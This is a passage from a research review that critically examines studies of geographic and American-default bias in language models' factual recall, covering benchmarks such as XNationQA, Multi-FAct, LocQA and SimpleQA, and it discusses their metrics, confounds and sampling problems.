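| People, 150 questions | 77.8 | 72.8 | 62.0 | 76.8 | 78.8 | 73.3 |
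| Things, 20 questions | 15.5 | 8.0 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| Things, 150 questions | 46.5 | 43.0 | 37.8 | 45.0 | 34.3 | 39.5 |

Given enough questions, the models identified famous Africans almost as often as famous North Americans. They had the facts needed to identify most of these Africans but needed more questions to do so, which fits a Western default better than missing facts. More questions do not always help, however. When the target was the University of Otago in New Zealand, one model used its last six questions to rule out the United Kingdom, Canada, Europe, Australia, Asia and the United States, then stopped without identifying it.

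For things, Africa came first at both limits and North America came last in the longer game. The North led in the comparison by country, but the two comparisons use different samples, which can change which region appears to do better. A list of Africa's 100 most-viewed things can consist of world-famous animals and monuments. Taking ten things from every country brings in many obscure ones from small states, and most small states are in the South.

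### How much fame explains

Neither sample holds fame constant, since the most-viewed American probably has far more readers than the most-viewed person from Tuvalu. Lalai and colleagues tried to measure the effect of fame using each entity's page views on English Wikipedia and how often it appears in Dolma, a public collection of training text. They concluded that neither measure could fully explain the regional gaps.

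Their figures leave more room for fame than that conclusion suggests. They express the effect of page views as an odds ratio, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For people in the 20-question game, a 1% rise in page views multiplied the odds by 1.002 to 1.003. Lalai and colleagues describe such effects as minimal, but 1% is a tiny change in fame. Because their model uses the logarithm of page views, the effect of a tenfold rise is

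(odds ratio for 1%)^(100 × ln 10) ≈ (odds ratio for 1%)^230

which comes to between 1.6 and 2.0. A person with ten times the page views therefore had up to twice the odds of being found. For things, the ratio was 1.000 to three decimal places, so page views made little or no difference.

Gemini's odds of success in the short game were 3.9 times as high for Northern people as for Southern people. At the higher of the rates relating page views to success, page views would have to differ roughly a hundredfold to produce the whole gap. Differences that large surely exist between American film stars and the best-known people of a small island state, but Lalai and colleagues don't report the typical page views in each group, and their regressions of success on fame don't include region. A direct check would compare Northern and Southern people with the same number of page views.

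English page views are an uneven measure of fame because they don't count people who read in other languages. The scoring could also favour well-documented regions. The judge is the same model as the guesser, so if the model has little information about an entity, the judge may answer a question incorrectly and mislead the guesser.

Playing in a local language did not help. When allowed 150 questions, Gemini identified 95% of the famous Asians in English, 89% in Hindi and 72% in Mandarin. Lalai and colleagues conclude that language had little effect on the gaps between regions. Language did have a large effect on the overall success rate for identifying things, which averaged 45% in English and 46% in French but 16% in Hindi and 10% in Turkish.

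### Monuments, leaders, wars and parks in nine countries

Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Know About My Nation?*, built the XNationQA benchmark from complete lists of entities instead of the most famous ones. It covers 1,760 entities in nine countries. The questions ask where a country's UNESCO World Heritage sites and national parks are, when its leaders were born and when its wars began. Each question has four answer choices, so random guessing would score 25%. The wrong choices for places are other regions of the same country, and those for dates are five to ten years off.

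These are GPT-4's scores, averaged over seven languages, with the four topics weighted equally in the last column:

| Accuracy (%) | Monuments | Leaders | Wars | Parks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 96 | 81 | 80 | 93 | 87 |
| China | 85 | 63 | 94 | 86 | 82 |
| United Kingdom | 93 | 53 | 77 | 98 | 80 |
| India | 96 | 56 | 71 | 87 | 78 |
| Japan | 92 | 46 | 82 | 88 | 77 |
| Spain | 93 | 55 | 59 | 83 | 73 |
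| Germany | 80 | 59 | 78 | 67 | 71 |
| Mexico | 94 | 46 | 57 | 77 | 68 |
| Russia | 94 | 50 | 31 | 73 | 62 |

The United States ranks first, but China, India and Japan all rank above Spain and Germany, which Tanwar and colleagues call counterintuitive. Other evidence also suggests that the American advantage does not extend to every Western country, though several of the differences have more ordinary explanations. GPT-4 did unusually badly on German monuments and parks when the questions were in Russian, which lowers Germany's average. The published percentages for China are consistent with a sample of only 11 wars and 5 parks. GPT-4 scored 31% on Russian wars, but the facts are probably not obscure, because Mixtral, usually the weaker model, scored 56%.

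Complete lists also don't make the questions equally hard. The name of the Indian site "Hill Forts of Rajasthan" contains the answer, and models will score higher on a country with many such names. The lists match entities by type but not by fame, so a British prime minister may be far better known than a Mexican president.

The source of the answers is less of a problem in XNationQA than in most other studies. Tanwar and colleagues took the answers from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, and filled in the missing ones by hand. But the nine countries in XNationQA are all large and well documented, and none is in Africa or South America, so it provides little evidence about the places where recall is likely to be worst.

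The language of the question made a bigger difference than the country for some models:

| Accuracy (%), all countries | English | Spanish | German | Russian | Hindi | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82 | 81 | 81 | 76 | 69 | 69 | 62 |
| Mixtral | 88 | 82 | 82 | 75 | 19 | 38 | 34 |

Mixtral's 19% in Hindi is below chance, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Missing knowledge of the entities can't be the main problem, since Mixtral did better than GPT-4 in English. Tanwar and colleagues also counted how many entities a model got right in every language, as a share of those it got right in at least one. For monuments, the share was 63% for GPT-4 and 2% for Mixtral. When they counted only English, German, Spanish and Russian, Mixtral's share rose to 72%.

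### Biographies checked claim by claim

*Multi-FAct* (Shafayat, Kim and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure, across regions, what models invent when they write freely, which multiple-choice questions can't show. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write biographies, in nine languages, of the people who led each country in 2015. GPT-3.5 translated the eight non-English versions into English. The researchers then used a version of FActScore, in which the small open model Mistral 7B split each biography into single claims and an automatic checker looked for support for each claim in the person's English Wikipedia article.

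GPT-4's scores varied much less by continent than by language:

| Share of claims supported | Africa | Americas | Asia | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.607 | 0.632 | 0.613 | 0.607 |
| Spanish | 0.624 | 0.641 | 0.627 | 0.640 |
| Swahili | 0.643 | 0.637 | 0.585 | 0.610 |
| Bengali | 0.579 | 0.574 | 0.585 | 0.589 |
| Arabic | 0.493 | 0.559 | 0.485 | 0.522 |
| Korean | 0.481 | 0.501 | 0.490 | 0.476 |
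| Chinese | 0.453 | 0.502 | 0.479 | 0.514 |
| Average of all nine languages | 0.566 | 0.594 | 0.565 | 0.576 |

Shafayat and colleagues report a strong bias toward American and European leaders. Part of their evidence is that these leaders dominate the 20 highest-scoring biographies in almost every language. But some regions can dominate a top 20 even when regional averages are close, and here the average for the Americas is less than three points above Africa's. Europe and Africa tie in English. The Americas also include Latin America and the Caribbean, so their lead isn't clearly a Western one.

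The score does not measure how much information a biography contains. The Bengali biographies scored nearly as high as the English ones but were shorter and had fewer correct facts. A vague claim also counts as much as a precise one, so a model gets the same credit for writing that a leader attended "a renowned university" as for correctly naming MIT.

The subjects all held similar posts, but they weren't equally famous (one was Barack Obama), and English Wikipedia doesn't cover them equally well. In one of the paper's experiments, Shafayat and colleagues checked claims against Wikipedia in other languages and found that the scores became less accurate as the articles got shorter, because short articles leave out many true facts. The same problem would lower the score of a leader with a short English article, even if the model's biography were accurate.

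The differences between languages persisted in later models. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 0.70 in English but 0.45 in Korean and 0.36 in Bengali.

### Scholars and their co-authors

Kalhor and Mashhadi (2025), in *Remembering Unequally*, built differences in fame into the test. They chose 1,596 scholars from eight world regions and ten fields, half of them highly cited and half much less cited. They gave three models each scholar's name and field and asked for a list of co-authors. Their measure is the share of real co-authors that the model finds:

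DNE = (real co-authors whose surnames match a name on the model's list) / (real co-authors)

The researchers calculated Discoverable Name Extraction (DNE) with two databases, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. For OpenAlex, they divided by the length of whichever database's list was shorter.

| Average DNE | OpenAlex: highly cited | OpenAlex: less cited | Google Scholar: highly cited | Google Scholar: less cited |
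|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Mixtral | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Kalhor and Mashhadi expected highly cited scholars to have an advantage in every region. With OpenAlex data, these scholars had a statistically significant advantage in all eight regions for both DeepSeek and Mixtral. With Google Scholar data, the advantage was not significant for DeepSeek in Sub-Saharan Africa or for Mixtral in North Africa. The researchers interpret this to mean that the models' training data covers less-cited scholars from these two regions relatively well.

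Another possible reading is that a model recalls both highly cited and less cited scholars poorly, which would also produce a small gap. "Highly cited" also probably means fewer citations in Africa than in Oceania, Europe and North America, which had the highest median counts. The exceptions also vary by model. Sub-Saharan Africa was one of only two regions where Llama 4 Scout showed a significant advantage for highly cited scholars with both databases.

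The choice of database matters because, on average, only 8% of all the names in a scholar's OpenAlex and Google Scholar co-author lists appear in both. OpenAlex lists an average of 172 co-authors per scholar, and Google Scholar lists 15. Google Scholar's lists depend on scholars adding co-authors to their own profiles, which may be more common in some regions than others.

Matching by surname creates another regional problem. To allow for spelling variants, the rule counts two surnames as a match if they are more than 60% similar, so "Wang" matches "Yang" and "Li" matches "Liu". A model could therefore score well on some East Asian scholars by listing common surnames. When Kalhor and Mashhadi raised the threshold to 90%, much of the apparent recall disappeared, although highly cited scholars still scored higher than the others. DeepSeek's OpenAlex scores fell from 0.70 to 0.33 for highly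 cited scholars and from 0.35 to 0.10 for the others.

The researchers also dropped refusals and lists with no basis in the databases before calculating the scores. This probably removed some of the worst results for little-known scholars. Llama's overall average of 0.44 is possible only if about 70% of its remaining answers concerned highly cited scholars, although such scholars made up half of the sample.

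### Companies by country

There is little evidence on companies, and most of it comes from one study. Havaldar and Santus (2026), in *When RAG Fails to Equalize*, tested six models with multiple-choice questions on 2,135 companies from 15 stock-market indices. The questions cover each company's headquarters, founding year, industry and key people, with answers from Wikipedia. All six models were generally more accurate on companies from large English-speaking markets than on those from smaller or less documented markets.

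Each question gives either a name or a fact and asks for the other. For example, a question might name a company and ask for its headquarters, or give the headquarters and ask which of four companies is based there. Llama 8B got 67% right when given the name and 57% when given the fact. GPT-5 mini got 89% right in both cases. Questions that start from a fact resemble LOFTI's task of finding an athlete from a given village, but they are easier because the right name is among the options.

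Havaldar and Santus checked whether company size explained the differences between markets. They sorted the companies in each index into five groups by revenue and found that the markets still differed after adjusting for these groups. But the groups rank companies only against others in the same index, so a company in the top fifth of Ghana's 33 can have far less revenue than one in the top fifth of the S&P 500.

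The indices also cover companies of different size ranks in each market, and the lists are not matched across countries for how famous the companies are. Germany's DAX contains the country's 40 largest listed companies, while the British list is the FTSE 250, which excludes the 100 largest. The Japanese set has 458 companies and the Indian set has 98, about twice the membership of the Nikkei 225 and NIFTY 50 respectively, perhaps because the researchers' software also collected former members.

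Supplying the opening paragraph of a company's Wikipedia article raised accuracy in every model but did not close the gaps between markets. Havaldar and Santus conclude that retrieval helps most where models are already strong. Their finding appears to conflict with the fact-checking results of Coelho and colleagues, in which supplying the right article almost eliminated the regional gap.

The mix of questions may account for some of that conflict. Havaldar and Santus removed questions about headquarters, founding years and people when the paragraph didn't contain the answer. This removed all of Ghana's questions about key people and 73% of its headquarters questions, compared with 19% of the headquarters questions for the S&P 500. They kept every industry question without checking that the paragraph answered it. Ghana's score with the paragraph therefore depends much more on industry questions,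 for which the "perfect" evidence may not contain the answer.

Company size strongly affects recall even within one country. In *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked models for the annual revenue of 17,621 companies listed in the United States and accepted answers within 10% of the true figure. For GPT-4o, a tenfold increase in market value multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5. At that rate, if the model were right about 60% of the time for one group of companies, it would be right about 19% of the time for companies worth a hundredth as much.

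The models also gave more wrong figures for larger companies, because they were more likely to give a figure for those companies. They may give no answer for an unfamiliar company.

Most companies on Ghana's stock exchange are worth well under a billion dollars, while a typical S&P 500 company is worth tens of billions. This difference in size alone could produce a wide gap in recall between the two markets, even if a model recalled companies of the same size equally well in both countries.

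## LocQA: whose facts a model gives when no country is named

LocQA is a set of locale-ambiguous questions that researchers at Google Research, Bar-Ilan University and the University of Cambridge published in April 2026. Unlike LOFTI and most of the other tests described so far, it doesn't name a country, so the only clue is the language of the question. Mor-Lan and colleagues tested 32 models on 44 short questions, such as when the fiscal year starts or whether a driver may turn right on a red light.

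### Questions that fit many countries

The 44 questions are in English, Spanish, French, German, Hebrew, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Chinese. Sixteen bilingual annotators translated them and looked up the answers for countries with at least a million native speakers of each language. This gave 49 combinations of language and country, called locales, and 2,156 answers, one per question in each locale. The United States, Canada and Switzerland are each paired with two languages, so the locales cover 46 countries. Twenty of the locales use Spanish. Three are in Sub-Saharan Africa (South Africa, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo), and Arabic is not included.

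The translators had to keep each question ambiguous about the country. Israelis call their parliament the Knesset, but that word would reveal the country, so the Hebrew version uses the general word for a parliament.

The models received only the question and answered freely. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then compared each response with a list containing the American answer and the answers for the countries that share the question's language, and picked out which of these the response gave as correct. If a model replied to a Hindi question with a British fact, the judge would usually find no match. LocQA therefore detects an American default but not a Western default in general.

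### Measuring the American default

The measure of US bias compares how often the American answer appears with how often it would be right by coincidence. For a language L, it is

B_US = (1/|Q|) Σ_q [A_US(q) ∈ M(q, L)] − (1/(|Q| |C_L|)) Σ_q Σ_c [A_US(q) = A(q, c)]

Here Q is the set of questions, M(q, L) is the model's response to question q in language L, C_L is the set of countries for language L, A(q, c) is the correct answer for country c, and A_US(q) is the American answer. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if not. A model's overall score is the average over the 11 languages other than English, with each language weighted equally.

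Suppose a model gives the legal drinking age as 21 when asked in Indonesian, for which the locales are Indonesia and Malaysia. The American limit is 21, so the question counts as 1 in the first term. The limit is also 21 in Indonesia and, since 2017, in Malaysia. If the answer key has 21 for both countries, the second term is also 1, and the question adds nothing to the bias. If the key still has Malaysia's old limit of 18, the second term is ½, and the same response counts as half a point of bias. In Japanese, an answer of 21 would count as a full point, because Japan's limit is 20. A response that gave 20 for Japan and 21 for the United States would also count as a full point.

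Indonesia's drinking age is an unfortunate example of an American default for Mor-Lan and colleagues to use, because the local answer can't be distinguished from the American one.

### How often American answers appear

American answers appeared in 50% of responses, compared with the 26% expected from coincidence. The average bias was therefore 0.24. It ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3, an open model from the United Arab Emirates, to 0.42 for xAI's Grok 4. Four kinds of response count as US-centric:

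| Kind | Share of responses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion: adds the American answer to a correct local one | 17.5% | Asked in Korean for an international phone code, a model lists Korea, the United States and Canada, and Japan |
| Selection: picks the local option that matches the American one | 8.7% | Asked in Spanish for the emergency number, a model answers 911 |
| Erasure: replaces the local answer | 6.5% | Asked in French when the constitution was signed, a model gives the date of the American one |
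| Framing: uses the United States as a point of comparison | 1.4% | Asked in Spanish how many forms verbs have, a model compares Spanish with English |

Most of the remaining American answers were correct by coincidence.

An American answer is not always clear evidence that a model defaults to the United States. Spain's emergency number is 112, but Mexico, which has more Spanish speakers than any other country, uses 911. A model asked for the emergency number in Spanish would also answer 911 if it assumed the user was Mexican.

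Models that gave fewer usable answers tended to have lower US bias because they had fewer chances to show it, so a low score is not always a good sign. In 18.2% of responses from instruction-tuned models, the judge found neither a local answer nor the American one, and the share ranged from 5% to 51% between models. When Mor-Lan and colleagues left these responses out, the ranking of the models stayed broadly similar (rank correlation 0.81).

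The default also depends on the subject:

| Subject | American answers found | Expected by coincidence | US bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| State and country | 41% | 10% | 0.30 |
| Language | 69% | 46% | 0.23 |
| Holidays and calendar | 67% | 47% | 0.20 |
| Leisure and culture | 38% | 31% | 0.07 |
| Law | 59% | 54% | 0.05 |

Law has the least room for bias, because many countries share the American answers, but its excess is low even relative to that limit. It is 11% of the largest possible excess, compared with 34% for questions about state and country. The published lists for law and for leisure and culture have only three questions each, so one unusual question could change either result considerably.

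### Countries that share a language

A second measure records which country a model favours among those that share a language. For each country c, it divides the country's share of the matches in the model's responses by the share it would have if the model answered for a randomly chosen country each time:

B_R(c) = P_obs(c) / P_exp(c)

A value above 1 means that the model favours the country, and a value below 1 means that it neglects it.

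For example, a question in German about the national currency could be answered with the euro, for Germany and Austria, or the franc, for Switzerland. If one of the three countries is picked at random, the answer is the euro two times in three. A euro answer matches both Germany and Austria, so the expected shares of matches are 0.4 for Germany, 0.4 for Austria and 0.2 for Switzerland. If a model answers only "the euro", the observed shares are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The ratio of observed to expected share is then 1.25 for Germany and Austria and 0 for Switzerland.

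If the model lists both currencies, every country gets a third of the matches. The ratios become 0.83, 0.83 and 1.67, so a complete answer seems to favour Switzerland. Lists raise the scores of countries with unusual answers, so even a model that always answered completely would not score as neutral.

In Spanish, the models favoured the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina over Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French, they favoured France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

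A country's ratio tends to rise with the logarithm of the number of people who speak the language there (r = 0.64), by about 0.19 for each tenfold increase in speakers. The logarithm explains 41% of the variation between locales, while the plain number of speakers explains 14%. Mexico has nearly 40 times as many people as Uruguay, but the fitted line puts its ratio only about 0.3 higher. The gap would be much larger if a model guessed the user's country in proportion to the number of speakers.

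Accuracy on TiEBe had little relation to a country's population, but TiEBe names the country in each question. A model could be equally accurate about two countries and still answer for the larger one when the question names neither.

Population also leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has far more French speakers than Belgium or Switzerland but is among the most neglected French-speaking countries. Its neglect fits better with its poverty or the small amount of text about it, but Mor-Lan and colleagues report no test of either explanation.

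### Why instruction tuning raises one bias and lowers the other

A base model only continues text, and instruction tuning trains it further to respond to requests. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of about a dozen open models, giving both versions the same three solved examples on neutral subjects, such as the planet closest to the Sun.

In every model family, the tuned version had a higher US bias than the base version. Larger models also had a higher US bias than smaller ones, with or without tuning. Regional bias, measured as the average distance of the ratios from 1, generally fell with tuning.

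They suggest this happens because tuning teaches models to list several answers. A base model tends to give one country's answer, while a tuned model might give answers for three. Longer lists spread the matches more evenly among the countries that share the language, but also give the American answer more chances to appear. Models whose lists grew more tended to have larger increases in US bias (r = 0.95). The correlation between list growth and falling regional bias was weaker and could be due to chance (r = 0.47, p = 0.146).

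Part of the first correlation comes from the scoring formula. It counts any response that includes the American answer, however many others it includes, but calculates the expected rate as if each response gave only one answer. A model that lists more answers therefore tends to score higher even if it has no preference for the United States. Mor-Lan and colleagues call the rise a "Cultural Alignment Tax", but tuned models may mostly be showing an association that base models also have.

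### When the question names the country

The researchers repeated the test with the country stated, as in "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" More accurate models tended to have a larger share of errors that contained the American answer (r = 0.49), and the correlation was stronger among models with over 70% accuracy (r = 0.64).

Their explanation is that weaker models make many kinds of mistakes, and the random ones disappear first as models improve. Mistakes caused by a strong association with the United States persist longer, so they make up a larger share of the mistakes that remain.

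A stronger model can have a larger share of American errors and still make fewer of them. Suppose one model is right 70% of the time and 10% of its errors are American, while another is right 90% of the time and 25% of its errors are American. The first makes 3 American errors per 100 questions and the second makes 2.5. The share may also be inflated because the judge is told to count the American answer as present even when the response mentions it only as a comparison. Some of these errors could therefore be ordinary mistakes followed by a remark about the United States.

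### Whether an extra American answer is bias or help

Intrusion is the largest category and the hardest to call a fault. The Korean question about a phone code doesn't specify a location, and a Korean speaker in Los Angeles would need the American code. The response also labels each code with its country, so it is unlikely to mislead anyone.

The size of the bias depends largely on how one treats these responses. Without the intrusions, American answers would appear in about 32.5% of responses, which is 6.5 points above the expected rate instead of 24. The formula would also give the highest possible US bias to responses that correctly listed the answer for all 20 Spanish locales, because the United States is one of those locales and every such response would include the American answer.

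The argument for calling intrusion a bias depends on which country a model adds. If a model regularly adds the United States, and seldom the other places where speakers of the language live, it treats one foreign country as relevant to everybody. Mor-Lan and colleagues believe that models do this, but they calculated the score only for the United States. Calculating it for Germany or China as well would show whether models favor American answers or just tend to give foreign examples.

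A more practical test is whether the response makes clear where the American answer applies. *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) grades responses to real questions from chatbot users by a rule of this kind, under which an American answer is not a fault if the response identifies it as American. Even so, a US-centric default was among the four most common failures of the three models tested, along with flattery, encouraging users to rely too much on the model, and poor handling of vulnerable people. Web search did not consistently improve the responses. The questions were in English, so this is evidence about what English speakers outside the United States receive, not about other languages.

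By that test, most labelled lists are not faults, but erasure clearly is, because a French speaker who asks about "the constitution" and gets only the date of the American one has no local answer to choose.

### Whether the local fact is present but unused

Adding the missing context can show whether a model that gave an American answer can also give the local one. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025), Veselovsky, Argin and colleagues compared models' performance on local-language questions without context and English questions that stated the culture. They call the difference the explicit–implicit localization gap, and it was larger for smaller models.

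This comparison changes the language as well as the context, so part of the gap could come from models being better at English. A further experiment makes that less likely to be the whole explanation, because the gap shrank dramatically for every model and language when the researchers kept the local language and put a word from the relevant culture before the question. One word can't supply facts about a country's cities or names, so the models must already have had much of the knowledge.

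Some of the gap also comes from cautious refusals, which count against the model even though they aren't Western defaults. Without stated context, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names. But stating the culture also made answers more stereotyped.

Other evidence that models have more local knowledge than their answers suggest comes from Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*. They gave about 80 models questions in English and in 13 other languages, and stated the country in the local questions. For each language, they estimated two differences in ability between the local language and English:

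KnowledgeGap = LocalGap − GlobalGap

GlobalGap compares a model's accuracy in a local language with its accuracy in English on questions that need no local knowledge, and LocalGap does the same for questions about the local culture. GlobalGap averaged −0.79, so the odds of a correct answer to a general question were about 2.2 times as high in English. On local questions, models did better in Chinese and French than in English, but about the same or worse in most other languages. KnowledgeGap, which is LocalGap minus GlobalGap, was positive in 98% of the combinations of model and language. For Telugu and Nepali, LocalGap averaged −0.27 and GlobalGap averaged −1.22, giving a KnowledgeGap of 0.95 in favor of the local language.

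Zhang and colleagues conclude that local languages give better access to local knowledge, but models' weaker command of those languages hides this advantage. Translation could also produce some of this pattern. The general questions come from an English benchmark and were translated into the local languages, while the cultural questions come from local sources and were translated into English. If translation makes a question slightly harder, it lowers the local-language score on general questions and the English score on cultural ones, and both effects raise KnowledgeGap. Native speakers removed poor translations, which should reduce the problem but may not eliminate it.

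*Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen, 2026) looks for unused knowledge inside 18 open models that reliably name Zeus, Jupiter and Thor but are much less consistent about their counterparts in Finnish, Slavic, Egyptian or Chinese mythology. It uses probes, simple classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal activity. The paper concludes that the models represent the less familiar figures internally but fail to produce them in the answer, and that the language of the question affects which ones they can produce. However, a probe can find information that the model cannot use. Calderon and colleagues found a similar gap between storing and recalling rare facts.

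Models also fail to apply what they know about customs. According to *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o mini and the open model Qwen3-8B could recognize a taboo when asked about it directly but broke it when an English question raised it only indirectly.

### Steering a model toward a country

If a model has the knowledge, changing its internal activity might bring it out even when the prompt doesn't name the country. Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this on three small open models in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, most of which respond to a recognizable subject. One feature, shared by Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey, responded to olives and olive oil.

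The researchers ran about 200 statements on each of 22 places through a model and kept the features that best indicated which place a statement was about. To steer toward Thailand, for example, they took the average strength of these features for Thai statements and subtracted the average for the other places. They converted the difference into a direction v in the model's internal activity and added it while the model was writing:

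h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activity, h′ is the new activity and α sets how strongly to steer.

The researchers also used the features to measure which countries the model defaults to. On creative-writing prompts that named no country, 33.1% of responses from Google's Gemma 2 9B most resembled the pattern for the United States, and 26.9% most resembled the one for the United Kingdom. Stating the user's country lowered these shares to 19.8% and 15.5%, averaged over all the target countries. Steering spread the responses still more evenly across countries, but this result partly follows from the method, because the researchers steered with the same features they used to measure the default.

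Comparisons of the finished texts are better evidence. Two LLM judges chose between a response produced by steering alone and one produced by stating "I am from [country]". Steering won 48% of the comparisons and lost 24% on how well the text reflected the culture, and won 53% and lost 17% on how rare the cultural references were. Combining steering with the statement beat the statement alone by a wider margin.

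| Steering against stating the country (wins / ties / losses out of 25) | Steering alone | Steering and stating the country |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 5 / 9 / 11 | 13 / 7 / 5 |
| Israel | 5 / 10 / 10 | 9 / 10 / 6 |
| Russia | 10 / 5 / 10 | 11 / 6 / 8 |

For Thailand, steering alone won 19 comparisons and lost 3. Khanuja and colleagues take results like this as a sign that the model has relevant knowledge it doesn't use by default. For Egypt and Israel, they suggest that steering strengthens the right associations but, for reasons they don't know, doesn't identify the country clearly enough without its name.

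The judges graded how Thai or how unusual a text was, not whether its details were true. An invented cartoonist with a convincing Marathi name, like the one Mixtral produced for LOFTI, could score well on both measures. The experiment shows that models can draw on more local associations than they normally do, but it doesn't show that they have the correct facts.

### Telling the model where the user is

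Developers already have a simpler remedy, which is to include the user's location in the instructions. Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, studied what this does to requests that have nothing to do with location. They gave five models 100 open-ended prompts for each of 193 countries, putting the country in a profile above the request, in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), or in both. They then counted how often the response mentioned the country:

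| Responses mentioning the country (%) | Profile | System prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.3 | 21.6 | 31.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.2 | 12.5 | 24.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.1 | 6.7 | 21.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.0 | 3.8 | 11.1 |
| GPT-5 nano | 9.3 | 12.2 | 10.3 |

Without a location, the rate was at most 0.04%. When a user in Kiribati asked for a metaphor involving time, Qwen3-8B wrote that time is a tide in Kiribati. When a user in Kyrgyzstan asked for a sentence with certain vowel sounds, Llama wrote about residents of Bishkek and a rug market.

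Even a profile that gave the location as "Unknown" raised Llama's rate to between 0.5% and 2.9%, and models wrote phrases such as "in the kingdom of Unknown". However, most of the increase came from real locations.

Models mentioned the country most often for users in Oceania and generally least often for users in Asia. A country's GDP per person and internet use did not predict the rate. The count covers only explicit mentions, so it misses stereotypes that don't name a place.

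Col and Chan acknowledge that many users want local answers. An American emergency number could be dangerous in Kiribati, whereas a metaphor set there is odd but harmless. They did not test questions like LocQA's, so their results show a drawback of supplying the location but not how much it improves factual answers. The difference between 3.8% and 16.0% for Claude suggests that developers can reduce this drawback by choosing where to put the location.

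A system could also infer the country from a user's earlier conversations. *LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with requests such as one for reliable mobile carriers, where only an old conversation on another subject revealed the user's location. On the 895 hardest requests, which depended on location, age, or religion and culture, a standard search of past conversations put the relevant one among its top five results less than 1% of the time. This is close to a worst case, because the researchers chose conversations that resembled the request as little as possible. When models had no such context, most of their answers to location-sensitive requests assumed a Western setting. Okite and colleagues would prefer models to admit uncertainty or give several answers, although LocQA's formula would count some of those multiple answers as biased.

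### Which people and things models suggest

Unlike LocQA's questions, many everyday requests, such as one for three actors or companies, don't have a right answer for each country. Kumar and Mhatre (2025), in *UnWEIRDing LLM Entity Recommendations*, gave ten models requests of this kind for 44 types of entity. They graded each suggested entity's country of origin by how WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic) it is.

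When the models received no further instructions, 79.8% of the results counted as WEIRD. Each model's published percentage corresponds to a whole number of questions (GPT-5's 25.0% is 11 out of 44), so the percentages appear to be shares of questions rather than the average scores that the paper's formula describes. Kumar and Mhatre used the least WEIRD of three attempts at each question, so these figures probably understate how WEIRD a typical response is.

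Asking for demographically diverse examples lowered the share of Western entities to 57.7%, and adding an instruction to think about how to avoid bias lowered it to 52.5%. A warning about legal consequences worked less well, at 68.9%. The models could therefore name many more non-Western entities than they did by default.

The number of countries represented rose from 78 to 101, but the added variety was uneven. India and China accounted for many of the new examples, with 104 and 57 mentions, and the United States still had 323, down from 348. The paper doesn't state whether the later counts cover one set of instructions or all five, so the small drop in US mentions is hard to interpret.

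Products were the most WEIRD category, at 100% without instructions and 90% with the most effective ones. The rate for people fell from 92.2% to 67.8%, and the rate for organizations fell from 86.7% to 70.0%. The rates for places and events started lower and fell further, perhaps because places and events are more obviously connected to a country.

These suggestions are not factual errors, as an American emergency number would be in France. An iPhone is a reasonable example of a product almost anywhere, and the study does not estimate what share of WEIRD examples would be fair. Its results are better evidence of what models choose when unconstrained than of what they can recall. *LocQA* has a similar limit in English, because an American answer is correct for a large share of the people likely to ask.

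## Rewriting translation tests and arithmetic problems for other regions

Many widely used tests were not designed to compare countries, and their questions come mostly from English sources. Researchers who need a version in another language often translate the questions and keep the American names. Azime, Belay and colleagues (2025) report in *Bridging the Culture Gap* that about 30% of new African-language datasets rely on translation. Rewriting a test for another region lets researchers check how far a model's score depends on the original names and places.

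### How an average hides a region

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, is a set of 4,326 short factual questions. In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) classified all of them and found that 362 (8.4%) refer to the Global South. Of these, 128 are about Colombia, and 117 of those ask when a municipality was founded. The other 234, or 5.4% of the full set, cover the rest of the Global South.

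If a model's accuracy on those 234 questions fell from 60% to zero, its overall score would drop by only about three points. (*ListQA* has the same weakness, with 78% of its questions about North America.) A separate score for the Global South would not solve the problem, because almost a third of it would come from questions about founding dates in a single country. A model that got 60% of the other Global South questions right but missed all of the founding dates would score 41%, which is 19 points lower.

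*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) had already reported the Colombian cluster. Haas and colleagues counted 119 questions and suspected that one person wrote them. Zahra and colleagues state this as a finding, but it remains an inference because OpenAI's release doesn't identify the writers. Zahra and colleagues also graded every question for cultural narrowness on six dimensions. Their human coders agreed less often than they would by chance on two of the six, including the one about the Global South, so the counts are more reliable than the grades.

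Haas and colleagues cut the set to 1,000 questions by allowing only one per source document, removing near-duplicates and resolving conflicting answers, which broke up the cluster. They also balanced the subjects and answer types, but not the countries.

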